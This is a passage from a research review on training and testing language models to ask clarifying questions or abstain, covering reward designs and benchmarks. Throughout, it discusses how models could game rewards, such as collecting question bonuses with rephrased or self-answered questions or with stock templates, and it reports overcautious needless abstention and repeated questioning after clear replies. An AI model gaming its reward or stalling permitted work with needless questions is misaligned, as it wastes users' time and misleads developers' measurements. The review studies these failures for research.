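Shaikh and colleagues then trained Mistral 7B, first on example conversations and then on preference data from UltraFeedback, and tested it at ten points during the preference stage. As this stage went on, the model agreed less with the human supporters about when to clarify (a correlation of −0.78). But it did not clarify less often, with a rate of 0.5% after the first stage and 0.9% after the second. This suggests that preference training affected where the model asked questions more than how many it asked, though the evidence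 is thin because rates this low amount to perhaps ten messages or fewer.

The team also tried to restore the questions with a prompt that told GPT-3.5 to clarify when necessary. Its clarification rate rose from 0 to 1.2%, but its agreement with the human supporters about when to clarify stayed no better than chance. It scored −1.7 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, compared with 48 between people. However, the human supporters' choices are only a rough guide to where a question was needed, and these models are now several generations old.

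### Judging a question by the turns that follow

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suggest that questions lose such comparisons because annotators who see only the next message are comparing a complete answer with a question that has not yet helped anyone. They propose letting each annotator answer the question and see the model's next reply before judging. In their experiments, simulated users took the place of human annotators.

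Each simulated user i expects an answer y_i, and the model gives the final answer ŷ_i after that user's reply. With k users, the score of a question is

(1/k) Σ [ŷ_i = y_i],

where the bracket is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they do not. A direct answer gets the share of users who expected it, and a tie goes to the direct answer.

Suppose that, for the query about who played Santa, three of four users mean the 1947 film and one means the 1994 remake. Answering "Edmund Gwenn" at once scores 0.75. Asking which film the user means scores 1 if the model knows both casts. If it knows only the 1947 cast, asking also scores 0.75, and the tie-break favours answering. The reward therefore favours a question only when the model being trained knows enough to use the reply. But the tie-break is the only penalty for asking, so one user in a hundred with an unusual reading would be enough to justify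 asking everybody.

The team trained three small models on questions from web searches. The table gives F1 scores, which here measure, from 0 to 100, how well a model's answers match the answers different users expected.

| Version | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at once | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, trained on judgments of the question alone | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
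| Always asks, trained on judgments of the later answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on judgments of the later answer | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Basing the reward on later turns of the conversation led all three models to ask better clarifying questions. But the versions that asked every time scored highest, and they improved even on user questions that annotators had marked as unambiguous. On those, Llama 2 scored 25.4 when it answered immediately and 38.3 when it always asked first.

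The simulated user saw the expected answer before replying, so a clarifying question could help the model even when the user's meaning was plain. The team discarded replies that stated the answer outright, but the remaining replies could still hint at it by narrowing the possibilities. This training can therefore reward a model for asking when it understands the request but doesn't know the answer.

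The version that could choose whether to ask for clarification asked on 56 to 61% of questions. For Llama 2, its choices matched the annotators' ambiguity labels 53.7% of the time, while random choices at the same rate matched 52.1%. These figures imply that it asked on roughly 58% of the ambiguous questions and 53% of the clear ones, a d′ of about 0.13, where zero would mean it asked equally often on both. A separate copy of the model, trained only to predict whether asking would recover more answers, matched 59.0% of the labels, which gives a d′ of about 0.4.

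Human labels may be the wrong standard for a model with gaps in its knowledge, so the team also checked how well the choices identified the unambiguous questions that the model could answer correctly without help. The selective version was right 61.9% of the time on this measure, compared with 55.4% for random choice. The model learned something from the reward about when to ask, but much less than it learned about what to ask.

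The source of the possible answers in the first training examples also mattered. Some came from human annotators, and others were sampled from Llama 2. When later-turn training was added, examples with Llama 2's answers led to higher F1 than examples with human answers did, by 2.4 points for Llama 2, 1.5 for Llama 3 and 0.6 for Gemma. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that examples should reflect what is ambiguous to the model being trained.

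### Doubts that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers often train them by rewarding final answers that a program can check, which is close to the first reward in the arithmetic above. On a mathematics problem with a known solution, the model gets credit for the right number and none for pointing out that a quantity is missing.

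In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. They count a response as abstention if it asks for clarification, admits ignorance, adds a suitable caveat or points out a false assumption. One of their examples asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without stating the dog's weight. Asking for the weight is the most useful response, but "I don't know" counts equally.

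Two reasoning models abstained 24% less often, on average, than the ordinary models they were built from. They also abstained less on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training had made them more accurate. Letting one of them, s1.1, reason for longer raised its accuracy, but its abstention rate stayed level on some datasets and fell on others.

These two models learned mainly by imitating reasoning written by other models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of a reward. Tülu 3, a family of open models with published checkpoints from each stage of training, allows a more direct test. The models abstained less after the stage that rewarded checkable answers, but on questions with missing context the sharpest drop came earlier, during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples in that stage included few such questions. So a reward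 for correct answers is one cause of the decline, but probably not the only one.

The reasoning often expressed doubt that the final answer left out. A model might note that a problem lacked a quantity, assume a value, and then give a definite number. When the judge model read the reasoning along with the answer, it found more expressions of uncertainty, including on questions that had an answer. Some of this doubt was probably a habit of the reasoning style, since s1 learned to write "Wait" and criticise its own steps. Doubt that appears regardless of the question is not evidence that the model detected missing information.

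Kirichenko and colleagues checked for unnecessary abstention by measuring precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, and found it generally high. Precision differs from a false-alarm rate because it also depends on how many questions in the test have no answer.

In one of their experiments, which resembles the restoration test, a system prompt describing when not to answer raised abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision. This result fits a raised threshold for abstaining better than a lost ability to recognise unanswerable questions, because models without that ability should have abstained in the wrong places when prompted. The researchers doubt that a prompt can repair what they see as a basic weakness in reasoning about uncertainty, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

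### Is shorter reasoning the remedy?

If long reasoning leads a model past its own doubts, a reward for stopping earlier might help. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found that models typically noted missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning on unanswerable questions, then carried on. The team designed a reward called SURE to discourage this:

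r = 0.5 + 0.5 · accuracy − 0.5 · (n − k)/n.

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer or an appropriate abstention and 0 otherwise. The reasoning has n sentences, and sentence k is the first to mention that something is missing. A model that first mentions the gap in sentence 5 and abstains correctly earns about 0.63 if its reasoning runs to 20 sentences and about 0.92 if it stops after 6. It could also earn more by waiting until the end to mention the gap, but the trained models generally shortened their reasoning instead.

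The table compares SURE with a reward for accuracy alone and with one that combines accuracy and a simple length penalty. Except in the last column, the results are for AbstentionBench questions, averaged over three models with about 4 billion parameters each, and exclude subjective questions and those with false premises. The last column covers a wider set of tests and includes a fourth, larger model.

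| Training reward | Abstained when appropriate | Answered correctly when possible | Tokens of reasoning on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 69% | 72% | 1,261 |
| Accuracy only | 85% | 69% | 1,170 |
| Accuracy and length penalty | 84% | 64% | 243 |
| SURE | 77% | 72% | 591 |

All three rewards improved abstention. The one with no term for length improved it most on these questions and barely shortened the reasoning, so the experiment does not show that shorter reasoning was the cause. All three also gave credit for abstaining when a question lacked an answer, as about 60% of the training examples did. The improvement is consistent with a model abstaining more once abstaining can increase its reward.

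SURE still has an advantage because it preserved correct answers while cutting reasoning on unanswerable questions by more than half. The length penalty lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 8 points. That loss could come from more wrong answers or from needless abstention, and the table doesn't show which. Tsvilodub and colleagues report needless abstention for only one of the SURE models, which abstained on 18% of answerable questions in a separate test. They don't give that rate for the model before training, so it is unclear whether the model got better at distinguishing when to abstain or became more likely to abstain overall.

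The training mix itself favours abstaining. When 60% of examples have no answer, a model that always abstains is right 60% of the time without having to detect uncertainty. A model that always answers, with 72% accuracy on the answerable examples, is right on only 29% overall. The prompt also included a warning that information might be missing and an instruction to abstain if it was, a more favourable setting for abstaining than an ordinary request.

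### Rewarding the content of the question

Rewarding a model for asking creates the opposite problem, because the model may learn to ask questions whether or not they are useful. A bonus for any sentence that ends in a question mark is the easiest to exploit. A model could collect it by rephrasing the user's request as a question. It could also answer its own question in the same turn, as *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* observed. Developers therefore try to reward questions for what they achieve.

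In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Clariti, to ask about incomplete software bug reports. After supervised fine-tuning, it often asked about details already in the report, and it relied on stock questions that would suit almost any report. Reinforcement learning can make it rely on stock questions even more. If most reports omit the software version and most users know it, "Which version are you using?" consistently earns a good score, and training converges on a few such templates.

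To prevent this, the researchers scored each set of questions in four stages:

- **Redundancy.** What share of the questions ask for something the report does not already contain?
- **Diversity.** How different are the questions from one another and from the model's questions about other reports?
- **Answerability.** What share have answers in the complete version of the report?
- **Relevance.** Do they seek the kinds of information that matter most for fixing bugs?

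A set of questions that fails one stage scores zero for that stage and does not reach the later ones. The final reward is the average of the four scores. The order of the stages matters because a redundant question is easy to answer, and a template question may be answerable for many bug reports. If the model could earn points for answerability first, it would have little reason to look at the particular bug.

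The relevance weights came from an analysis of 700 attempts to fix bugs from incomplete reports. Error messages and other descriptions of the failure had the largest weight (0.34), ahead of hints about the solution (0.18) and software versions (0.16). The uncertainty ranges for these effects overlapped, so the order is tentative.

In the main test, each model could ask one set of questions about a bug report. A simulated user answered them using the complete version, and a separate coding agent then tried to fix the bug. The table shows the results on 250 incomplete reports.

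| Source of questions | Questions per report | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0 | 22.4% |
| Clariti, supervised fine-tuning only | 1.5 | 24.2% |
| Clariti, without the answerability stage | 2.5 | 24.4% |
| Clariti, without the relevance stage | 2.2 | 32.0% |
| Clariti, all four stages | 3.0 | 36.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6% |
| Complete report, no questions needed | – | 41.6% |

Clariti recovered most of the performance lost to incomplete reports, and it asked fewer questions than GPT-5. The two models differ by only three bugs fixed, which could easily be chance, but Clariti's gain over supervised fine-tuning is too large to be chance.

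Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude from the ablations that unanswerable questions harm the coding agent by filling its context with useless text. The answerability scores support this less clearly than the success rates do. The share of answerable questions was 37% with all four stages and 34% without the answerability stage, a small difference beside the 12-point gap in bugs fixed. The share was 38% after supervised fine-tuning alone, when the agent fixed few bugs, so later training must have improved some quality of the questions that this score does not capture. The main results include no ablation for redundancy or diversity, so the evidence that the diversity stage prevents templates comes mostly from training curves and examples.

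One example shows the intended effect. A report described unwanted spaces in a PDF but left out the error details. GPT-5 first asked about software versions and configuration, and it also asked the user to examine an intermediate file for signs of how the program had laid out the text. Clariti first asked for screenshots of the correct and incorrect output, then for a short example, then for versions.

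This question fits the bug, but it also asks for error information, the category with the highest relevance weight. Such requests made up 26% of Clariti's questions and 10% of GPT-5's. A model could get part of this improvement by learning a fixed order of priorities and filling in details from the report, regardless of how uncertain it is about the bug. Because the weights are the same for every report, a general preference for error messages would earn the same reward as a judgment that this bug requires one.

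The study did not measure false alarms either, because every report in the test was incomplete. In one case Clariti asked nothing, while GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions and GPT-5 Nano asked only redundant ones. Clariti can therefore stay silent, but the study does not show how often it would do so when given a complete report.

### Rewarding a reply that changes the next action

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, take a different approach and reward the effect of the user's reply on the model itself. After the model has asked a question, received a reply and acted, training scores the same action twice, once with the real reply in the conversation and once with "No information found" in its place. If the action has L tokens y_1 … y_L, the reward for the question is

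r = (1/L) Σ [log P(y_j | reply, y_1 … y_{j−1}) − log P(y_j | placeholder, y_1 … y_{j−1})].

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier conversation. Suppose, for simplicity, that the action is the single token "Gwenn". If the model gives it a probability of 0.9 after the reply "1947" and 0.5 after the placeholder, the reward is log(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59 nats. If the user has already named the film and the model asks anyway, both probabilities are close to 0.9 and the reward is almost zero.

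InfoPO works like an answer-swap test inside training, because a model that ignores the reply gets no credit for asking. It also credits the right question when an agent later makes an error in a long booking process, whereas a reward for finishing the task does not.

A reply can change the model's next action without improving it, so a broad or irrelevant question can score well. "Tell me everything you can about what you want" may bring a long reply that affects every later word. Asking for the user's name may lead to "Thanks, Sam", a phrase that is very unlikely without the reply. Kong and colleagues checked for this problem and report that high rewards were concentrated on turns relevant to the task.

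They also prove that success requires information. If the user has one of M equally likely goals and the agent must identify it with an error rate of at most δ, the expected total information reward must be at least

log M − h(δ) − δ log(M − 1),

where h(δ) is the entropy of an event with probability δ. With four goals and an error rate of 10%, this is about 0.95 nats. The result shows that information is necessary, not that collecting more of it is useful. It also assumes that the comparison without the reply averages over everything the user might have said. The fixed placeholder only approximates this, and "No information found" may itself change what a model does next.

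InfoPO combines the information reward with an outcome reward to keep the agent focused on its task. The information reward has the most weight when all sampled attempts at a task have the same outcome, and less when some succeed and others fail. This helps when every attempt fails, because training would otherwise have no signal. But the information reward also has the most weight when every attempt succeeds, so training strongly encourages the model to seek influential replies on tasks it can already do.

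InfoPO outperformed GRPO and similar training methods by 14 to 16% on benchmarks of preference elicitation, collaborative programming and tool use. These benchmarks measure task success, so an agent can score well while asking unnecessary questions. The results are good evidence that the reward teaches agents to get and use information, but weak evidence about whether it teaches them to ask only when they need to.

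Abstain-R1 (2026), by Zhai, Liang and Kang, instead rewards the clarification that follows a refusal to answer only if it identifies the missing fact. "Could you give me more details?" fails this check, as does a correct refusal with the wrong explanation. The check is stricter than a bonus for asking and doesn't reward long replies. But it still compares the model's words with a reference, so a model could pass by learning which kinds of fact the makers of the data usually removed.

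### What a model could earn without being uncertain

The table compares four invented models to show how strongly each kind of reward favours asking when uncertain over following a fixed habit. Suppose that half of all requests are clear and half have two equally likely readings. One question always settles which reading is meant, and a model that knows the reading always answers correctly. One model always answers at once, and another always asks. A third follows a cue, such as the length of the request, that correctly indicates whether to ask for 90% of clear requests and 90% of ambiguous ones. The last asks exactly when it is uncertain.

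| What earns reward | Always answers | Always asks | Follows the cue | Asks when uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct first reply | 0.75 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Correct final answer, minus 0.1 per question | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| The same, plus a bonus of 0.2 per question | 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| Choosing the response that later turns favour, with ties going to answers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
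| Effect of the reply on the next action, in nats | 0 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

Rewarding the first reply favours a model that never asks, while the bonus favours one that always asks. An information reward alone scores constant asking the same as asking only when uncertain, because a pointless question doesn't change the score. InfoPO uses its outcome reward to break this tie. Clariti's four-stage reward is not in the table because all its training reports were incomplete, so the model never had to learn not to ask about complete ones.

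The uncertainty-driven model scores higher than the other three under only two of these rewards, and its lead in the second row is very small. Replacing the cue with the model's own uncertainty raises the average reward by 0.025 per request, so a model that learns to rely on the cue during training may keep doing so. If the cue were always right, there would be no difference in reward.

Changing the training requests can affect this more than adding a bonus can. Suppose developers add long requests with missing facts and short, complete requests until length correctly indicates whether facts are missing only half the time. Under the reward in the second row, the model that follows length then earns about 0.83, while the one that asks when uncertain still earns 0.95. The advantage of using uncertainty is now five times as large as before, under the same reward.

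## Does asking carry over to unfamiliar requests and long tasks?

A model can use a cue to detect missing information only as long as the two occur together. Users' requests often differ from the training examples (distribution shift), and the cue may then mislead the model. Machine-learning researchers call it shortcut learning when a model adopts a rule that works on its training data because of such a coincidence and fails when the coincidence no longer holds.

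Suppose an office assistant learned when to ask clarifying questions from examples in which incomplete requests were short and complete ones were long. A user writes "Cancel order 58213." The request is complete, but the assistant asks for more details. Another user writes 200 words about a team dinner on 14 March, including the guest list, allergies and budget. The message doesn't say which city the dinner is in, and the team has offices in Leeds and Bristol. The assistant books a table in Leeds without asking.

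The table shows one such model in three invented settings. In each, it asks a clarifying question on 80% of short requests and 10% of long ones.

| Setting | Incomplete requests that are short | Complete requests that are short | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 90% | 10% | 73% | 17% | 1.6 |
| Customer emails | 40% | 40% | 38% | 38% | 0 |
| Notes between experts | 20% | 60% | 24% | 52% | −0.8 |

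The model follows the same rule in every setting, but its selectivity (d′) falls to zero in the second and turns negative in the third, where it asks more often about complete requests than about incomplete ones. Testing on new requests from the training source would only reproduce the result in the first row.

### New topics with the same kind of omission

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, tested whether a trained habit of asking carries over to new subjects. To build their benchmark, AskBench, they had a language model remove or blur details in exam questions and list what it had removed. Another model plays the user and reveals a detail only when the tested model asks for it. The tested model has three turns and must answer on the last.

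Qwen2.5-7B was trained by reinforcement learning on altered maths and medical questions. Before its last turn, the model earned 1.0 for a question that covered every listed detail and 0.8 for one that covered some of them. It lost 0.8 for a question that covered none and 2.0 for answering too early. The table shows how often the model obtained every listed detail before answering, and how often its answer was right.

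| Test questions | Subject in training? | All details obtained, before / after | Correct, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | Yes | 34% / 83% | 42% / 73% |
| Medical exams | Yes | 1% / 56% | 29% / 65% |
| Graduate-level science | No | 15% / 84% | 9% / 46% |
| Reasoning puzzles | No | 30% / 63% | 44% / 61% |

After training, the model obtained all the details in 69% of cases on average for subjects it had trained on and 73% for new ones, so it did no worse on unfamiliar subjects.

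However, Zhao and colleagues used the same procedure to remove details from the training and test questions, and the same model judged the dialogues in both. A student model that had learned to detect traces of this procedure would do well on all four sets. Similarly, the ambiguity neurons in Llama, Mistral and Gemma could have worked on two datasets because they detected length. Every question in this test also lacks some detail, so always asking for more would not lower a model's score.

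Part of the trained model's accuracy gain on incomplete medical questions probably has nothing to do with asking, because its score on complete ones also rose, from 65% to 94%. Gemini 2.5 Pro obtained every removed detail in only 12% of cases and still answered 57% correctly, close to the trained model's 62%. Apparently, many of those details weren't needed to answer correctly, or a strong model could guess them.

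Two further tests come closer to measuring transfer to a new kind of omission. The first used maths problems from QuestBench, each missing exactly one needed value. The trained model obtained that value before answering 84% of the time, up from 38% before training. This is good evidence that it learned more than the traces of one procedure, although these problems too are always incomplete.

The other test used IN3, the task instructions also used to test the CLAIM students, which do include clear tasks. Before training, the model asked questions on 65% of the vague tasks and none of the clear ones. After training, it asked on 94% of the vague tasks and 38% of the clear ones. With a standard correction for the rate of zero, d′ was about 1.9 before training and 1.7 after, while the criterion fell from 0.6 to about −0.6. Training therefore seems to have lowered the model's threshold for asking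 without making it more selective. This evidence is weak, because the rates fit a sample of just 17 vague and 8 clear tasks, but it is the study's only evidence on selectivity.

A second version of the model provides similar evidence. Zhao and colleagues trained it on questions containing false claims and rewarded it for challenging them. When questions had missing details, it obtained all of them in 81% of cases, compared with 68% for the version trained to ask for them. But it also kept asking after it had every detail in 14% of cases, compared with 3% for the other version, and it asked questions about half of the clear IN3 tasks. A general habit of questioning the user before answering would explain all three results.

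Transfer can also be partial. CLAIM's best student model gained only about half as much accuracy on CLAMBER as on CLAIM's own synthetic benchmark.

### Vague, contradictory and unhelpful replies

In most training dialogues, the user cooperates and answers the clarifying question. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests what models do when the user does not. It follows each of 1,020 ambiguous requests with a clarifying question and simulates six kinds of reply to each question. The model must then either ask again or answer. Answering counts as correct if the user gave a precise reply or refused to say more. If the reply was vague, contradictory, off-topic or factually wrong, the model should ask again.

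The table shows how often five of the ten models asked again. In the last column, asking after a vague reply counts as a hit and asking after a precise reply counts as a false alarm.

| Model | Vague reply | Contradictory reply | Precise reply | Refusal | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 92% | 63% | 64% | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 97% | 51% | 86% | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 82% | 31% | 59% | 1.4 |
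| Qwen2.5-72B | 68% | 73% | 6% | 40% | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37% | 42% | 3% | 27% | 1.5 |

Luo and colleagues conclude that models tend to answer too early. That is true of Qwen2.5-7B, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked again after nearly two thirds of the precise replies. The two models are about equally selective and differ mainly in their thresholds for asking. All five models distinguish unhelpful replies from helpful ones, so asking carries over to conversations that go badly. But as with RegretBench, a model could get this result by reacting to phrases like "Sort of, I guess".

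When a user refuses to answer a clarifying question, the model remains as uncertain as before, but asking again is unlikely to get a better response. Gemini asked again after 86% of refusals. A model that asked only when a question was likely to help would stop, but a model that asks whenever it is uncertain would ask again, and so would one that has learned to follow an unanswered question with another.

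The paper also reports that accuracy falls as the dialogue gets longer, but this may be because a turn is scored as correct only if the earlier turns were correct too. GPT-4.1 was right on 78% of first turns and, according to the breakdown by type of reply, on 72% of second-turn decisions. Multiplying the two gives 56%, close to the reported second-turn accuracy of 57%, and the other nine models show the same pattern. If so, GPT-4.1's 56% on the third turn would mean that it chose correctly about 89% of the time after getting the earlier turns right, compared with 81% on the second turn with the same kinds of user.

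The kind of ambiguity made a larger difference. On the first turn, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked a clarifying question for 98% of requests with a vague goal, such as "Help me write a report", but only 27% of those with an unclear scope, such as "Tell me about quantum computing". A general answer to the second request may be reasonable. Still, a high rate of asking about one kind of ambiguity doesn't reliably predict the rate for another.

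### Ambiguous sentences in Chinese

Changing the language changes most of the surface cues at once. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity*, collected 900 ambiguous Chinese sentences and wrote an unambiguous version for each meaning. In one sentence, a doctor says it was someone's father who "kāi dāo", a verb that can mean either to have an operation or to perform one.

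Eight open models judged whether Chinese sentences were ambiguous. With a simple prompt, their accuracy ranged from 38% for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to 66% for DeepSeek-R1, and the reasoning models often called clear sentences ambiguous. The study did not measure how often the models asked clarifying questions. It also had no matching set of English sentences, so it does not show that Chinese made the task difficult.

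A much smaller language model, fine-tuned on sentences from the same collection, reached 95%. Its input also included each sentence's length, parts of speech and depth of grammatical structure. The large models had no such training, and part of the gap may come from regularities in how the annotators wrote and rewrote the sentences. When DeepSeek-R1's prompt included similar examples with labels, its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for ambiguous and clear sentences, rose from 63 to 87. It could have learned from the examples what the annotators meant by "ambiguous", or which features of the sentences went with the label.

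Wu and colleagues measured the probability that Qwen3-8B would answer "yes" when asked whether a sentence was ambiguous. If its answers depended on the sentence's meaning, this probability should fall when a clear version replaces an ambiguous sentence, but it did not fall consistently. Such a model could ask clarifying questions in the wrong places even if it asked exactly when it judged a request ambiguous, because its judgments do not reliably track ambiguity.

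### Long tasks

In a conversation, a model usually replies right after reading the user's request. An agent partway through a long task has read many files, web pages and error messages since the request, and it can keep working without ever addressing the user. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) observed when agents ask questions during such tasks without being told to. They gave three models a tool for asking the user and ran 100 sessions with each on underspecified office tasks in a simulated company.

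| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of first question | Questions in total | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through | 89 | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% | 23 | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | 0 | Not reported |

Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier", but its 52% rate of asking may well be too low, since every task lacked information. The sessions included no complete tasks for comparison, so they can't show whether the models ask mainly when information is missing. They do suggest that the models have a high threshold for asking when nobody invites questions. All three models asked more often on office tasks from the same benchmark when Pu and colleagues told them to ask about missing information, although the two studies used different selections of tasks.

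The information was missing from the start, yet the first question came, on average, close to halfway through the task. These late questions could still come from uncertainty if the agent becomes uncertain only when it reaches the step that needs the missing fact. Alternatively, the agent may have learned to ask at certain points in a task, such as after a tool fails. Measuring its uncertainty at several points before the question would help decide between these explanations, since under the first, uncertainty should rise shortly before the agent asks.

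A late question can be worth much less than an early one. In a separate experiment, the researchers supplied the missing fact at fixed points in the task. They expected its value to shrink as more work came to depend on a guess. Let C(t) be the share of the agent's actions up to time t that depend on the missing fact. If the agent cannot undo those actions, then

value of information at t ≤ value at the start × [1 − C(t)].

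If knowing the goal at the start raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points, and half of the actions so far depend on the goal, learning it now can add at most 20 points.

On a benchmark of short tool-use tasks, agents that weren't told the goal succeeded at least once in three attempts on 40% of tasks. This rose to 78% when they were told the goal a tenth of the way through, but only to 44% when they were told halfway through. When the missing fact was an input, such as which data source to use, the success rate was 33% without it, 46% when agents received it early and 36% when they received it halfway through.

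Gulati and colleagues conclude from these curves that no model asks at the best time. But the benefit of learning the goal declined most clearly on the tool-use tasks, while they observed spontaneous questions only on the office tasks, where supplying the goal made no reliable difference at any point because agents rarely succeeded even with complete instructions. Their claim that clarification after the midpoint is worse than none does not hold on a third benchmark, on software repair, where learning the goal 90% of the way through a task still raised success from 46% to 71%.

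### What agents do instead of asking

An agent that doesn't ask may still have noticed that something is missing. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded what 18 models did on 86 everyday tasks, with three attempts at each. In one task, a parent wanted to limit a child's tablet use. Claude asked about the device, while GPT gave instructions for several devices.

GPT and Claude models, except for some smaller versions, tended to state their assumptions when information was missing. Qwen's and Google's models more often filled in the missing information without asking or saying so. A stated assumption is some evidence that the model detected the gap, so counting only questions would underestimate how often GPT and Claude models detected one. When a model filled a gap silently, we can't tell from the records whether it was confident or uncertain.

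The models' habits carried over well from task to task. Song and colleagues described each model by its behaviour on 23 dimensions, including when it asked the user questions and how it handled missing information. When they matched profiles built from one half of the tasks to profiles built from the other half, the closest match was the same model in 90% of cases. This stability is not evidence that the models asked because they were uncertain, since a model that asked on a fixed share of tasks, whatever information was missing, would also have a very stable profile.

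A model's own account of when it asks questions is poor evidence of when it will ask on new tasks. When 14 of the models answered a questionnaire about their typical behaviour, 91% of the responses described the model as asking questions both before and after its first answer, but the models did this in 16% of cases.

Prompts changed some habits far more than others. Researchers told two Gemma 4 models to adopt whichever behaviour they showed least on each dimension. The smaller model's use of decorative symbols rose from 3% to 97%, but its rarest way of handling missing information stayed at 1.6%. In the larger model, the rarest way of handling missing information rose from 1.6% to 11.6%. An instruction that changes the form of a reply may therefore do little to change how a model handles missing information.

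### Why harder tasks bring more questions

Data from real use don't rely on artificial tasks or simulated users, as these studies do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude through its public API and Claude Code, the company's programming agent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Claude Code asks questions more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on simple ones. The software company Cosmic reports that, on the most complex goals, Claude asked questions in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%. Claude therefore stopped the work more often than people did, but this comparison doesn't show whether its questions were needed.

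If models ask because they are uncertain, they should ask more as tasks get more complex. A larger task tends to involve more decisions that the request doesn't settle, so there is more to be uncertain about. A wrong guess can also spoil more work, so an answer tends to be more valuable.

A habit of offering choices would also produce the same increase, even if the agent were no more uncertain on complex tasks. Suppose an agent has a 3% chance of stopping to offer options at each design decision, however clear the user's wishes are. If a turn on a simple task involves three decisions and a turn on a complex one involves six, the agent will ask in about 9% of the simple turns (1 − 0.97³) and 17% of the complex ones (1 − 0.97⁶).

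The reasons agents stop to ask are consistent with both uncertainty and a learned surface pattern. *How much freedom do we give AI agents*, a post on the vendor Darwin AI's blog, lists the most common reasons as presenting a choice between approaches (35%), gathering diagnostic information (21%) and clarifying a vague request (13%). An agent may present a choice that matters a great deal to the user, or may do so as a routine courtesy. People also phrase large requests differently from small ones, so the wording itself could prompt an agent to ask.

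A controlled version would give the agent each complex task in two forms, one where the user has already chosen an approach and given reasons, and one where the user has left it open. If the agent asks because it is uncertain, it should stop offering options when the user has already chosen. If it asks out of habit, how often it asks should depend more on the number of decisions in the task than on whether the user has already made them.

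### Wrong confidence or a broken link?

Asking too little in a new domain doesn't show that a model has learned only a surface pattern, because the model may be wrongly confident there. Suppose it has learned only one of the two meanings that lawyers give an abbreviation. It will put nearly all its probability on that meaning and act without asking, as uncertainty-driven asking predicts. The model is poorly calibrated in this case, but the link between its uncertainty and its asking may be intact.

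The rate of asking combines both. If u is the model's measured uncertainty, then in any domain

P(ask) = Σ P(ask | u) P(u),

where the sum runs over levels of uncertainty. A calibration failure on incomplete requests changes P(u), and a broken link changes P(ask | u). The table gives an invented example for incomplete requests, with only two levels of uncertainty.

| Domain | Model is uncertain | Asks when uncertain | Asks when confident | Asks overall |
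|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80% | 75% | 10% | 62% |
| New, wrongly confident | 20% | 75% | 10% | 23% |
| New, link broken | 80% | 26% | 10% | 23% |

The overall rate of asking falls by the same amount in both new domains. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to measure the model's uncertainty when it cannot ask, and compare how often it asks at the same level of uncertainty in the old and new domains. The researcher should also check how often the model's confident choices match what users meant. If the model asks as often as before at each level of uncertainty but its confident choices are often wrong, calibration is the problem. More training on clarifying questions would then help little, because the model could not identify which requests to ask about until it learned the second meaning of the abbreviation.

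AskBench, ClarifyMT-Bench, AgentHabit and the 300 office sessions include no such measurement, so they can't show which cause explains a low rate of asking. The puzzle experiments of Poelitz and colleagues come closer because they recorded the models' reported uncertainty. Look-alike pieces led to more mistakes but barely raised that uncertainty, which resembles the second row of the table.

The two failures can also be connected. A model's uncertainty may itself depend on a surface pattern, if a long, fluent request makes one reading seem certain. Such a model would ask as often as it should at every level of measured uncertainty, but still overlook the missing city in the request for a team dinner.

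The researcher can test this by mentioning the overlooked possibility without resolving it, for instance by adding "the team has offices in Leeds and Bristol" to the long request. If the link between uncertainty and asking is intact, the model should become more uncertain and ask which city the user means. The added sentence could itself trigger the question, so the researcher should also add it to a version of the request that already names the restaurant. If the model still asks about the city, it is reacting to the mention of two places.
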